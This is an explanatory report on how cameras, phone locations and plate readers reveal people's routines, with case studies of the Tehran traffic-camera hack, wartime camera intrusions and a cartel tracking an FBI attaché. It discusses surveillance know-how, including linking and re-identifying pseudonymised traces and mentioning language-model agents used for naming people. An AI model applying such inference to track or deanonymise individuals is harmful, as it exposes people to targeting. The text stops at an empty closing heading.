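# AI and pattern-of-life inference from compromised cameras, phones and location data

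## What pattern-of-life inference is and what data it uses

A pattern of life is a description of a person's regular places, times, routes and contacts, built from repeated observation. Pattern-of-life inference is the process of deriving that description from raw records such as camera footage, phone locations and vehicle sightings. The result might be a statement such as "this person sleeps here, works there and meets these people on Thursdays". Armies, intelligence agencies, police forces, advertisers and transport researchers all do some version of it.

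Most of the records come from the civilian sensor network, meaning the cameras, phones, vehicles and similar devices that record people while providing ordinary civilian services. Few of these devices are meant to document anyone's habits, but their records do, and the records persist. A patient person with enough footage and time could always work out a good deal from them. It is less clear how much machine learning adds once somebody has the data, and how often its answers are wrong.

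### One week in three sets of records

Joan, an invented bookkeeper at a building firm, drives to the office on Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday. On Wednesday afternoons she takes her father to a kidney clinic and sits in the waiting room for three hours. On Thursday evenings she sings in a church choir. On Saturday her brother borrows the car.

A traffic camera near the office films a grey hatchback at about 8:20 on four mornings. The footage shows the kind of car and, in good light, the driver's outline. It covers only a few seconds a day at one junction and does not show where the car came from.

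A weather app on Joan's phone logs her position every few minutes. This produces a location trace, a time-ordered list of places where a sensor recorded one device, vehicle or person. The two most obvious places in Joan's trace are the building where her phone stays overnight and her office. These are anchor places, the places a person returns to regularly, especially home and work. The trace also includes her visits to a clinic and a church. The app's maker stores her records under a random number, so her name isn't in the trace.

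A licence-plate reader, a camera with software that turns a photographed plate into text, correctly reads the plate on Joan's car about a dozen times on the main road. But its records don't show where any trip began or ended, and on Saturday they place the car across town while Joan is at home.

Someone who holds all three data sets can infer much more by combining them. The phone and the car pass the same point at the same minute each morning, which links the unnamed phone trace to a license plate, and a vehicle register links the plate to a name. The camera may add a face. The phone also corrects the Saturday mistake, because it stayed at home while the car moved. *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* (Macdonald, 2026) gives much the same list of what real phones reveal: home, work, restaurants, medical offices, houses of worship, and the friends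 whose phones move alongside.

The finished description is still wrong about Joan's health. She appears to be ill because she spends three hours in a kidney clinic every Wednesday, which looks like treatment, and more of the same data would only reinforce the error. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a US Supreme Court case about police use of phone locations, the US government made the related argument that one stop at a doctor's office does not reveal the reason for the visit. The Court answered that people reasonably regard some single trips as private, such as one to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer. Neither point helps Joan much, because she could lose a job over a wrong guess about her health as easily as over a right one.

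### Where the phrase comes from

"Pattern of life" is a military term. In *Archetypal Patterns of Life for Military Training Simulations*, Schatz, Folsom-Kovarik and colleagues (2012) dated its appearance in US military writing on culture to around 2008. They found writers from every service using the term but no definition of it. They apply it to whole societies. The typical rhythm of a street or a market forms a "baseline", and a marine who has learned it can notice a departure from it.

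Other early users tracked a single target. *Employing ISR* (Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell, 2008), a paper on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, describes American special operations in Iraq and Afghanistan from 2004 to 2007. Aircraft watched suspected houses and people around the clock, and analysts noted every place and person that a target visited. After enough hours, the analysts could recognise a man by his walk, his clothes, his companions or the way he parked. This took a lot of labour. The search for Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, used more than 600 hours of surveillance before the airstrike that killed him.

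Both meanings of "pattern of life" are still in use. *Activity-Based Intelligence*, an article from the US National Defense University's press, treats patterns of life as the means by which analysts tell abnormal activity from normal. It recommends first tagging every record with a place and a time, so that analysts can compare different kinds of records. (Joan's phone and car were linked this way.) The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Has CIA changed its strategy in Pakistan drone war?* (2011) reported that the CIA used what the agency called "pattern of life" analysis in its drone strikes. Civilian researchers now use the phrase for work that has no target. *SF-LIFE* (2026), a dataset of simulated people moving around the San Francisco Bay Area, includes one person who travels mostly between home and a school, and another who has hardly any regular places. If real people vary as much,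 an observer will learn some people's routines in days and barely learn others' at all.

### Images, phone locations and vehicle records

The three kinds of data differ in how precisely they record location, how often they record it and what they miss. Two American court rulings give unusually clear figures, probably because each side had reason to dispute them. One is the Supreme Court case already mentioned. The other is *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), in which a judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia compared 176 plate readers in Norfolk with an aerial camera programme that Baltimore's police had tried and dropped.

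| Record | How closely it fixes a place | How often | What it misses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial images, Baltimore | One person or car, as a blurred dot | About 12 hours a day, over some 90% of the city | Nights, some bad weather, anything indoors, faces | US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia |
| Phone-mast records | A sector of one-eighth to four square miles | 101 times a day on average, for one suspect | The exact address | US Supreme Court |
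| App locations (Google's Location History) | Within about 20 metres, sometimes with the floor of the building | Every two minutes or so, about 720 times a day | Phones with the service switched off | US Supreme Court |
| Plate readers, Norfolk | A known point on a road | 2 to 3 full plate matches a day, for two residents' cars | Everything between cameras, and who is driving | US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia |

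A circle with a radius of twenty metres covers about 1,250 square metres, and even the smallest mast sector is more than 250 times that size. An app record can therefore place Joan in the clinic, whereas a mast record shows only which neighbourhood she was in. App locations are this precise because the software combines satellite positioning with nearby Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and phone masts, though precision varies from place to place. The Google figures describe the service in 2019. In July 2025 Google moved these histories onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer police requests for them. Many other apps also collect locations, including weather, fitness, fast-food and ride-hailing apps.

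Cameras that cover more ground usually capture less detail. A street camera may capture a face but sees only one junction, while Baltimore's aircraft covered nearly the whole city but recorded people as dots. Some cameras also analyze what they record. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* describes cameras that read a car's plate and make on the device itself, and others that transmit a digital representation of each face along with the video. These representations are usually embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent images, people or traces so that similar items lie close together. A computer can compare two faces by measuring the distance between their embeddings. An intruder who taps such a camera therefore gets analysis that the owner's software has already done, which makes it harder to establish what the intruder's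 own AI contributed.

Plate readers leave the widest gaps. Norfolk's cameras photographed the cars of the two residents who sued the city, one about 475 times and the other about 325 times, in four and a half months. On days with several full matches, the sightings were on average 45 to 50 minutes and 2.5 to 3.5 miles apart. The gaps are wider for most drivers, because these two cars were among the 5% that the system recorded most often. The cameras stand in 75 clusters, and the judge compared their view to an aerial photograph covered by black paper with 75 holes in it. Still, a few hundred sightings of one car at the same few junctions would probably reveal its owner's working hours. The city generally deletes the records after 21 days, but this doesn't remove copies that somebody has downloaded. Cars that report their own position to the manufacturer produce records more like a phone trace.

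These gaps explain why investigators combine sources. Flynn and colleagues wrote in 2008 that intercepted signals can locate a target without revealing who it is, and that video can track a person without identifying them. In the Baltimore case, a federal appeals court found that the blurring protected people very little, since police could identify the person a dot represented by other investigative means.

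### What "compromised" covers

Data count as compromised here when someone uses them outside the control, or beyond the purpose, of the service that gathered them. This can happen through intrusion, when an outsider breaks into a system, or through a leak, when the holder leaves records exposed or a copy gets out. One security researcher quoted by Scientific American found more than 150 plate-reading cameras streaming openly online. Insiders with valid logins can also misuse data. Carscoops, a motoring news site, reports multiple examples of police accessing camera data improperly. The last route is resale. Joan's app needed her position to forecast rain. If its maker sells her location records to a data broker, a company that buys, combines and sells personal data gathered by others, the next buyer can study her week without breaking into any system.

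Resale may be legal, and calling it a compromise stretches the ordinary meaning of the word. This report does so because the inference, and the person's exposure, can be the same whether the data was stolen or bought. The routes tend to yield different material. An intruder may get a live view with no history, a buyer may get months of history with no names, and an insider may get a system that can be searched by name.

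Lawful purchase and police access also matter because they leave evidence. A court case can put the whole procedure on record, whereas people who hack cameras in wartime, as in the operation against Tehran's traffic cameras, do not publish their error rates. In the robbery case before the US Supreme Court, police asked Google for every phone within 150 metres of a credit union during the hour around the crime. Google returned records for 19 users without naming them. Officers cut the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, including movements outside the circle. Officers then cut the list to three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. The record shows that software logged the locations and people narrowed the list.

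The comparison is limited because the warrant let police start only with phones that had been near the credit union and see at most two hours of anyone's movements. A thief with a copy of the whole database would have faced neither limit and could have examined the movements of more than 19 people.

### Four different inferences

Accounts of surveillance often run together four conclusions that need different evidence and can fail separately.

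Linking means deciding that several records belong to one person, who may remain nameless. Linking is nearly automatic when the records share a plate number or a phone's identifier, although these identify a car or a phone rather than a person. Faces in a crowd and dots on an aerial image are much harder to link. One measure of the risk is uniqueness, the share of people in a dataset who can be singled out using a given number of known points.

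Naming, or re-identification, means linking records without a name to a specific, named person. Google could do this from its account details. An outsider has to use other information, and some researchers have used a language-model agent for this, which is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as web search. An error at this step makes anything that relies on it unreliable, because an accurate routine may be attributed to the wrong person.

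Learning a person's routine means finding their anchor places and usual times. This doesn't require knowing the person's name, and it can succeed even when what the routine means is unknown, as with Joan's Wednesdays.

Predicting or flagging behaviour goes furthest. A prediction might place Joan at the church next Thursday at seven. A flag marks her as unusual, or as a likely member of a group the operator is looking for. An operator can also flag people without knowing their names. Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* describes American drone attacks on people whose identities the CIA had not established, including convoys that merely resembled those of militant leaders. When President Obama first learned of the practice, the agency's deputy director reportedly said of the men on the ground that "we don't necessarily know who they are". An analyst can't use a location trace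 to distinguish a choir practice from a conspiracy if both meet on Thursdays at seven.

### Missing names and measures of error

Companies often describe location data as anonymous when the data are only pseudonymised, meaning that names are removed but each person's records stay linked, so the person may be identifiable. Joan's trace under its random number is an example, as are the batches that Google first gave the police in the robbery case. Each user's points stayed together in those batches, which the US Supreme Court calls "anonymized", and the second batch showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. Data are strictly anonymous only if nobody can reasonably trace them back to a person. An hourly count of cars on a busy road comes close. For published statistics, a method called differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what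 is published.

Three measures help in judging an inference. The false positive rate is the share of people outside the sought group whom a system flags. The base rate is the share of the whole population that belongs to the sought group. Precision is the share of flagged or named people for whom the result is correct. If software names the people behind a hundred traces and gets ninety right, its precision is 90%, and the other ten traces are attributed to the wrong people. When the base rate is very low, a system with a small false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

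## Tehran's traffic cameras and other cameras hacked in war

The operation against Tehran's traffic cameras is the best-known use of hacked cameras to learn people's routines. At about 9:40 a.m. on 28 February 2026, Israeli missiles hit a leadership compound near Pasteur Street in Tehran and killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Within days, newspapers reported that Israeli intelligence had watched the compound's bodyguards through the city's traffic cameras. Most of the details came from anonymous sources.

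### What the anonymous sources described

The fullest account is The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation. Two people familiar with the matter said that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier and had been sending the encrypted images to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. One said that one camera showed where senior officials' bodyguards and drivers liked to park their own cars. Algorithms then added details to a dossier on each guard: home address, hours of duty, route to work and, most importantly, the official they usually protected or drove.

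These patterns of life were the guards', and Khamenei didn't need to appear in any of them. An official can avoid cameras and phones, but the official's driver still has to get to work. Once an observer knows which driver serves which official, a parked car is evidence of who is in the building. One car on one day is weak evidence, because drivers swap shifts and fall ill. The evidence is much stronger when six or seven drivers who serve different officials all arrive at an unusual hour. The newspaper's sources did not describe this inference, but it is presumably why the assignments mattered most.

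Three weeks later, *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026), written for the Associated Press, cited two sources of its own, an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation and a person briefed on it. Both described the camera that overlooked the parked cars. Only the person briefed described the rest of the hacked network, including the access to almost every traffic camera, the servers in Israel and the algorithms. That account is so close to the Financial Times's that the same person may have spoken to both, in which case the second report adds less independent evidence than it seems to.

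The strongest claim for the cameras' role comes from an NPR report, Michigan Public's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), in which an unnamed senior Israeli defence official said that Israel's warplanes located Khamenei thanks to the hacked cameras. NPR said it had not independently confirmed the Financial Times' wider account of Israel combining the footage with billions of other data points. Officials have said very little on the record. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US joint chiefs of staff, attributed the timing to a "trigger event" involving Israeli forces and American intelligence, which could describe almost any source of intelligence. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the Associated Press, and the CIA declined to comment to the Financial Times.

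### Where the cameras fitted in

The camera feed was one of hundreds of streams of intelligence, according to the Financial Times. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026), Israeli officials said several others came from break-ins to payment platforms, to the hubs through which Iran routes its internet traffic, and to databases in which the security forces recorded emergency headquarters and fallback locations for leaders. Israel had also recruited insiders. The guards' phones were another suspected source of leaks until Iran restricted their use in 2025. Officials called the restriction only a temporary setback, because a guard who can't use a phone at work will check it as soon as the shift ends.

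The date of the meeting seems to have come from another source. *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran’s supreme leader* (Irish Times, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that the CIA tracked Khamenei for months and grew more confident about his locations and habits. The agency then learned that senior officials would meet at the compound on Saturday morning and that Khamenei would be at the site. It told Israel, and the two governments moved their attack from night to daylight. An anonymous source gave the Associated Press a similar account (Fortune, 2026). Both of the Financial Times' sources said that the Americans had a human informant. Israel had spent much of the previous year monitoring Khamenei's almost weekly gatherings with his closest advisers, and it learned that this one had moved from the evening to the morning.

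So by Saturday the agencies were mainly using the cameras to check what they already believed. The footage and tapped phone networks showed that officials were on their way and the meeting was on schedule. Israeli military doctrine also requires two senior officers, working independently, to confirm with high certainty that a target is at the location and who else is there.

The accounts don't fully agree, and the people who gave them had motives of their own. Crediting a camera draws attention away from a spy, and American officials had reason to stress the CIA's role. Most likely, the cameras showed the guards' routines and provided a final check, and someone with access to the leadership revealed the meeting.

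Khamenei's position at the moment of the strike is unclear. The Financial Times' sources expected him to hold a meeting in his offices. The New York Times placed him in a building near the one where security officials had gathered, and Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was with relatives on an above-ground floor of his residence. The attackers fired as many as 30 munitions at the complex, so they may not have needed to know exactly where he was, and the strike is a poor test of how precisely anyone had located him. It also killed the defence minister, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards and at least a dozen other senior figures. Khamenei's son Mojtaba survived with serious injuries and later succeeded his father, but his wife and daughter reportedly died. None of these reports says how many guards or drivers, the people covered by the dossiers, were killed.

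### How much of it was AI

The Financial Times text mentions "complex algorithms" and social network analysis but never uses the term "AI". Social network analysis is a mathematical method decades older than today's AI. It treats people as points and their contacts as lines between them, and it can pick out someone who connects many others despite holding a modest rank.

The AI label was added when others retold the Financial Times story. Berman (2026), in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*, summarised the story for the Times of Israel and wrote of "AI tools and algorithms". OECD's *AI-Driven Surveillance Enables Assassination of Iran's Supreme Leader* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, went further and stated that AI systems led directly to the killing. Software wrote that entry, which justifies the claim on the grounds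 that complex algorithms are "indicative of AI systems". Neither account is a separate confirmation, because both rely on the same few anonymous people.

In a CNN report carried by ABC15, an Israeli source described an AI-powered "target production machine" that Israel had built over the past decade. It takes in images, intercepted messages, satellite pictures and informants' reports, and produces a location as a 14-digit grid coordinate. A team of people validates its recommendations. The 14 digits show how precisely the system states a location, not how often it picks the right one. The officials who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer described a new, classified AI platform that searches the stolen data for clues to leaders' movements and behaviour. This may or may not be the same system. Nobody has said in public what the models do with a frame of video, or how often they are wrong. Omer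 Benjakob, who covers cybersecurity for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, told NPR that Israel very likely used advanced data-fusion techniques that a layperson would call AI, and the available evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security expert, argued to the Associated Press that AI has made a large difference. People who hacked a camera used to have to do "the real work of figuring out where the person was" themselves, he said, and software can now do much more of it. The amount of footage involved supports his argument. In 2022 a hacking group claimed to have broken into more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran. Five thousand cameras would produce 120,000 hours of footage a day, and watching it all live would take 15,000 people working eight-hour shifts. The hunt for Zarqawi, by comparison, involved 600 hours of aerial surveillance. Raz Zimmt,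 a former Israeli intelligence officer who now directs Iran research at a think tank, similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the data had always been available but nobody could process it.

Amit Assa, a former official of Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, described such operations differently. He said they rely on many sources, including undercover agents and bugged conversations. Cameras matter, in his account, because they let an officer with a "finger on the yellow button" see a face on a screen before deciding to strike.

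Schneier and Assa can both be right, since Schneier was talking about searching and Assa about deciding. Both were also speaking about such operations in general, so neither is evidence of what happened in Tehran. A more useful approach is to take the contents of the dossiers one at a time:

- **Parking places.** One camera showed these, and one patient analyst could have noted the cars at each change of shift. The best-attested part of the story is therefore the part that needed AI least.
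- **Routes to work.** Following dozens of cars across a city's cameras for months is very hard without software that reads plates or matches vehicles. AI probably deserves the most credit here.
- **Home addresses.** These could have come from the end of a car's route, from a phone's location overnight or from a stolen personnel file. If it was a file, no inference took place.
- **Protection duties.** Software could have inferred these from which guards and officials kept appearing together. A stolen roster or an informant would have done just as well.

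The list doesn't include the time of the meeting, which the reports mostly attribute to people. No published account shows that the strike would have failed without AI, though AI may well have made it possible to watch everyone's drivers instead of a chosen few.

There is also no count of how often the system was wrong. The Financial Times reported that algorithms had automated the work of sorting through false confirmations when tracking a target, but it gave no figure for the errors that remain. One possible error came in early March 2026, when Israel bombed the headquarters of Iran's Assembly of Experts in Qom, expecting dozens of members to be there choosing Khamenei's successor. They had met online and were unharmed. An Israeli defence official said the aim had been to stop the meeting, not to kill the members. If the strike was meant to kill them, it failed in a way that pattern-of-life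 inference is prone to, because they had changed their habits after the first attack. Successful strikes also get more publicity than surveillance that led nowhere, so the public record probably makes the method look more accurate than it is.

### The warnings Iran had

Iran's leaders had plenty of warning that cameras could be hacked. Kang and Mednick traced the warnings back to 2021, when an exile group leaked camera footage of abuses inside Tehran's Evin prison. The group that claimed to have hacked the 5,000 cameras in 2022 posted gigabytes of footage and internal data on the messaging service Telegram. These leaks showed that outsiders could get in, but not that anyone was following officials.

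According to Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary, Israel used Tehran's cameras during the June 2025 war to track a meeting of the Supreme National Security Council and then bombed it, injuring President Masoud Pezeshkian. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, told Iranian media that "all the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel" and that Israel would find out if officials moved.

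Five months later the leadership gathered above ground in central Tehran, although the compound had bunkers beneath it and an American fleet was offshore. A senior Israeli security official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that nobody could explain why. Other Israeli officials believed that Khamenei felt safer in daylight, and some Iran specialists told the Financial Times that he expected to die a martyr.

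### A network built to control dissent

Conor Healy, research director at IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, told the Associated Press that the surveillance systems authoritarian states build to secure their rule may make their leaders more visible than anyone else to people who want to kill them. Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest, and it uses facial recognition on subway cameras to find women who are not wearing the mandatory headscarf. Forbidden Stories, a journalism organisation, and its media partners found that the Iranian authorities make widespread use of a powerful Russian facial recognition program.

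Intruders could exploit Iran's internet controls as well as its cameras. Iran forced its internet traffic through central hubs so that it could cut citizens off during unrest. The messages of guards, advisers and relatives also passed through these hubs, where an intruder could collect them in one place.

One objection is that repression doesn't explain how Israel got into the cameras. Paul Marrapese, a security researcher, told the Associated Press that a scan in 2026 found nearly three million unprotected camera feeds across almost every country, fewer than 2,000 of them in Iran. Democracies also have ordinary traffic cameras at junctions. Sanctions had also left Iran with older systems and pirated software, which would have weakened its security whatever it used the cameras for.

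Healy's argument is stronger as a claim about what an intruder gains. A state that wants to find protesters needs cameras nearly everywhere, central access to them and software that recognises faces, and an intruder can use all of this equally well to find a minister. Scientific American pointed out that face data gathered to enforce the headscarf rule would also be useful to an intruder, though none of the sources quoted on the Tehran operation said that Israel used any. Healy's argument may also explain why Nabavian's warning had so little effect. Switching off the cameras would have protected the leadership from Israel, but in January 2026 the government was crushing nationwide protests and presumably wanted every camera it had.

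The new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, has taken the simpler precaution of avoiding phones and computers. Ynet's *Hasn't used a phone, computer for over 150 days* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Times, described Israeli and American intelligence in August 2026 relying on spies and leakers to establish whether he was alive and where he might be. Giving up these devices for privacy is a major sacrifice for a head of state, and few other people could do it.

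### Following people, watching troops and checking damage

Other armies and hackers have broken into cameras in wartime, mostly for purposes other than learning anyone's routine. The Wall Street Journal published an investigation of such cases on 11 October 2026 and put the number of internet-connected cameras worldwide at about 1.2 billion. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* summarizes the investigation, as does *養雞場攝影機監控軍隊動向？*, a Taiwanese article by 吳 (2026) that adds material from other outlets. IPVM's *Russian Military Used Hacked Cameras in Missile Strike on Capital, Alleges Ukraine* and Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) cover particular wars.

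| Intruder | Cameras | Use of the footage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Ukrainian hackers | A high-rise in Sevastopol, late 2022 | Watching troops: helicopters, ships and an air base | 吳 |
| Hamas | Southern Israel, before 7 October 2023 | Watching troops: army patrols | Kang and Mednick |
| Russia | Kyiv, January 2024 | Aiming missiles | IPVM |
| Russia | Border crossings and railway stations in and around Ukraine | Watching supplies | 吳 |
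| Iran | Jerusalem, June 2025 | Assessing strike damage | Financial Times |
| Iran | Israeli parking and road cameras, June 2025 | Following individuals | The Jerusalem Post |
| Unidentified hackers | A farm in northern Israel, early 2026 | Watching troops near the Lebanese border | The Jerusalem Post |
| Iran | Israel, the Gulf states, Cyprus and Lebanon, 2026 | Probably assessing strike damage | Check Point Research |

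Only the Israeli parking and road cameras were clearly used for pattern-of-life inference, or at least an attempt at it. Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, told a conference in December 2025 that Iran had used them to monitor prominent Israelis for possible attacks. Karadi is a named official, which the Tehran story lacks, but he speaks for one side in the conflict. The summary of his remarks doesn't include the targets' names, how long they were monitored or any sign that software tracked them. The June war lasted 12 days, which is long enough to spot someone at a junction but rather short for learning a routine. Iran seems to have used people to learn routines. Israeli prosecutors say that it bribed Israeli citizens and mapped a leading politician's jogging route that way, with no hacked camera involved.

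Watching troops can be similar, because patrols also keep to a timetable. According to Israeli media, Hamas used hacked cameras to monitor army patrols before its attack. It was tracking a unit, regardless of which soldiers were on duty. Much of this work needs no AI. The hackers in Sevastopol turned one camera, zoomed in and found a previously unknown air base near the airport, where Ukrainian forces later attacked aircraft and air defences. The Israeli farm camera overlooked a chicken coop. Its owner noticed something was wrong when the app's language changed to Arabic, and the cyber directorate helped secure the camera and point it away from the soldiers.

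Russia's operation at the border crossings was far larger. American, British and other agencies examined more than 10,000 targeted cameras in Ukraine, Romania, Poland and other nearby countries, and concluded that Russian military intelligence was probably tracking supplies on their way into Ukraine. Software would be well suited to analyzing that much footage. The summaries of the Wall Street Journal's investigation describe AI as a quick way to find troop movements in large amounts of video, but they don't connect it to this operation or any other case in the table.

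Aiming strikes and checking their results takes the least footage, since someone only has to look at the right place shortly before or after an explosion. After the attack on Kyiv on 2 January 2024, Ukraine's security service accused Russia of using hacked cameras there to adjust its missile fire. In Jerusalem, Iran used cameras to see damage that Israeli censors had kept off the air. Iranian operatives also got into a street camera facing the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot shortly before a missile hit the institute. The camera could have helped them aim, check the result, or both.

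Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, has the most systematic evidence on Iran. From 28 February 2026, the day the war began, it recorded a sharp rise in attempts to break into cameras in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus. Activity aimed at parts of Lebanon followed on 1 March. Because Iranian missile activity had affected the same countries, the researchers inferred that Iran wanted to see where its missiles landed. This inference is reasonable, but the researchers observed attempted break-ins, not what anyone watched afterwards, so the footage could also have served other purposes.

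The researchers also proposed treating a wave of such attempts as an early warning of missile attacks. Their own dates give some reason for caution, because an earlier wave targeted cameras in Israel and Qatar on 14 and 15 January, more than six weeks before the missile attacks. At the time, Iran had closed its airspace and reportedly expected an American strike.

Governments have mostly responded by asking owners to take more care. Ukraine's security service had blocked about 10,000 cameras by January 2024. Ukrainian authorities have secured or cut off about 40,000 since 2022, according to *軍 헬기 위치까지 추적"⋯전쟁 정보망 된 민간 CCTV* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the Wall Street Journal's findings. Gulf monarchies barred residents from filming Iranian strikes, and the United Arab Emirates arrested dozens of people for sharing footage. A researcher in Doha told the Associated Press that the bans were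 meant partly to protect the countries' reputations and partly to keep useful pictures from the Iranian military.

A week after the Hamas attack, Israel's cyber agency told people to secure their cameras, and it repeated the advice in June 2025 and March 2026, according to Risky Bulletin's *Iranian hackers are scanning for security cameras to aid missile strikes*. Hackers still broke into more than 250 Israeli cameras between April 2025 and April 2026, some of them near strategic sites, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026). The targets included licence-plate readers, as 정 reports. A plate reader can show when a particular car passes each day, though it is not much help in judging missile damage.

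## The tracking of an FBI official in Mexico City

States ran most of the camera operations described so far, but in 2018 a drug cartel did something similar with one hired hacker. *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes the case. The partly redacted report is by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which audits the department's agencies, including the FBI.

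The hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out "people of interest" for the cartel. One was the FBI's assistant legal attaché. The hacker used the attaché's mobile number to obtain the phone's location and a record of calls made and received. The hacker also used the city's camera system to follow the attaché and identify the people the attaché met. The cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

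As with Joan's phone and car, phone data and camera footage reveal more together. The phone could show which restaurant the attaché went to, and a camera could show who else was there. The auditors mention no attack on the attaché. The cartel tracked the attaché to find other people, as Israel did with the bodyguards in Tehran.

### How the FBI learned of it

The FBI seems to have found out only because someone connected to the cartel contacted one of its case agents. This person said that the cartel had hired a hacker who offered "a menu of services" for exploiting phones and other devices, and described the surveillance of the embassy and the collection of the attaché's phone data. The auditors cite the FBI as their source for the use of the cameras, and the case agent as their source for the intimidation and killings. They were examining how the FBI manages such risks, and used the case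 as an example provided by the FBI without investigating it themselves.

Each of these sources warrants caution. A cartel associate who approaches the FBI may want money or leniency. The FBI was seeking a larger budget for defences against this kind of surveillance, although the story embarrasses the FBI, which makes invention less likely. The general outline is probably right. The link between the surveillance and the killings is harder to assess, because a cartel has other ways to find informants, and the public version of the audit doesn't say how many people died or when. Reuters' *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025) noted that the hacker, the attaché and the victims remain unnamed. The FBI did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it referred questions from CNN (2025) to the Justice Department.

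The auditors refer to the "El Chapo" cartel, which Reuters took to mean the Sinaloa cartel of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, whom Mexico extradited to the United States in 2017.

How the hacker got the phone data is unclear. In one passage the auditors describe the hacker using the attaché's number to obtain the data, and in another they refer to "compromising" the phone. The first could mean that the hacker got the records from a phone company, or from someone who sells them, without touching the phone. Reuters changed its headline from "hacked phones" to "used phone data". How the hacker gained access to the cameras is also unclear. CyberScoop's *Hacker helped kill FBI sources, witnesses in El Chapo case* describes the hacker as having infiltrated them, but the auditors wrote only that the hacker "accessed" the system, which could also mean that the hacker bribed an operator or borrowed a login.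 A more secure phone would have protected the attaché against only some of these possible methods.

### What automation would have changed

Nobody has reported that AI was used, so the case gives some idea of what a criminal group could already do against one target with human effort. However, the hacker or the camera system may have used software that recognises faces and licence plates, which existed in 2018.

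As in Tehran, software would probably save the most work by following people from camera to camera. If someone had to watch a screen for 14 hours a day to follow one official, a month would take 420 hours, which is less than American forces spent watching for Zarqawi and presumably within a cartel's means. The real figure may have been much lower, because the phone's location could have shown the hacker which camera to open. Following 100 embassy employees this way would take 42,000 hours a month, or more than 260 people working full time. Software could remove most of that labour, but a cartel that already knew whom to watch would gain much less from it.

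AI would help less in identifying the people the attaché met. Facial recognition needs a collection of named faces, and a cartel's accountant may not appear in any collection that a hacker can get. But the accountant's colleagues would recognise the face immediately. The informants who can do a cartel the most damage are often people its members already know, so a member could identify them from a camera image. Identifying strangers would take more work, and a later section on language-model agents examines the cost of automating it.

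Software for analysing records also can't replace access to them. AI might help people gain that access, but the audit contains little evidence either way. In a December 2022 memo to the FBI's director, reprinted in the audit, the Inspector General wrote that advances in data mining, facial recognition and "computer network exploitation" (breaking into computer systems) had made it "easier than ever" for criminal networks and others to identify FBI personnel. The public version of the memo has no measurements to support this. The Mexico City case doesn't show a change over time either, but it does show that a criminal group could buy the capability by 2018.

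The cartel also had to decide which of the attaché's contacts were informants. An attaché meets police officers, prosecutors, diplomats, landlords and friends. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the attaché meets 200 people in a few months and ten of them are informants. A method that correctly identifies eight of the ten but wrongly flags 10% of the other 190 people would flag 27 people in total. Only eight of those 27, or about 30%, would be informants.

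Now suppose that the cartel automates the work and applies the same method to 100 embassy employees, who meet 20,000 different people. Most of these employees have nothing to do with informants, so only 50 of the people they meet are sources. The method catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 1,995 other people, so its precision falls to about 2%. The method is as accurate as before, but the base rate is lower because the hacker had chosen an FBI official, whose contacts were more likely to be sources.

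The auditors wrote of "potential sources", so some of the people the cartel attacked may never have talked to the FBI. Nobody has published an error rate for the cartel's identifications, and the cartel may not have cared how often it was wrong. A mistake does it little harm compared with an informant who keeps talking, so it might act on evidence that a police force could never use.

### "Ubiquitous technical surveillance"

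The FBI's name for this kind of threat is ubiquitous technical surveillance, which it defines as "the widespread collection of data and application of analytic methodologies" to connect people to things, events or locations. It sorts the data into five categories, which it calls vectors:

- **Visual and physical:** cameras, and people who watch or follow someone in person.
- **Electronic signals:** phones and other electronic devices.
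- **Financial:** payment records that lead back to an account holder.
- **Travel:** hotel stays, border crossings and plane reservations.
- **Online:** social media use and the advertising data that web browsing produces.

The Mexico City case combined the first two. The term is broader than pattern-of-life inference, because a single link can expose someone. In another of the audit's examples, the head of an organised crime family suspected an employee of informing for the FBI and searched the call log on the employee's phone for numbers that might belong to law enforcement. Finding one such call doesn't require knowing anything about the employee's routine.

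Some officials at the FBI and the CIA called the threat "existential". The public version of the audit gives a handful of cases in support but no count of how often such exposures happen, so it is better evidence that the harm can be severe than that it is common.

### Red team, strategy and training

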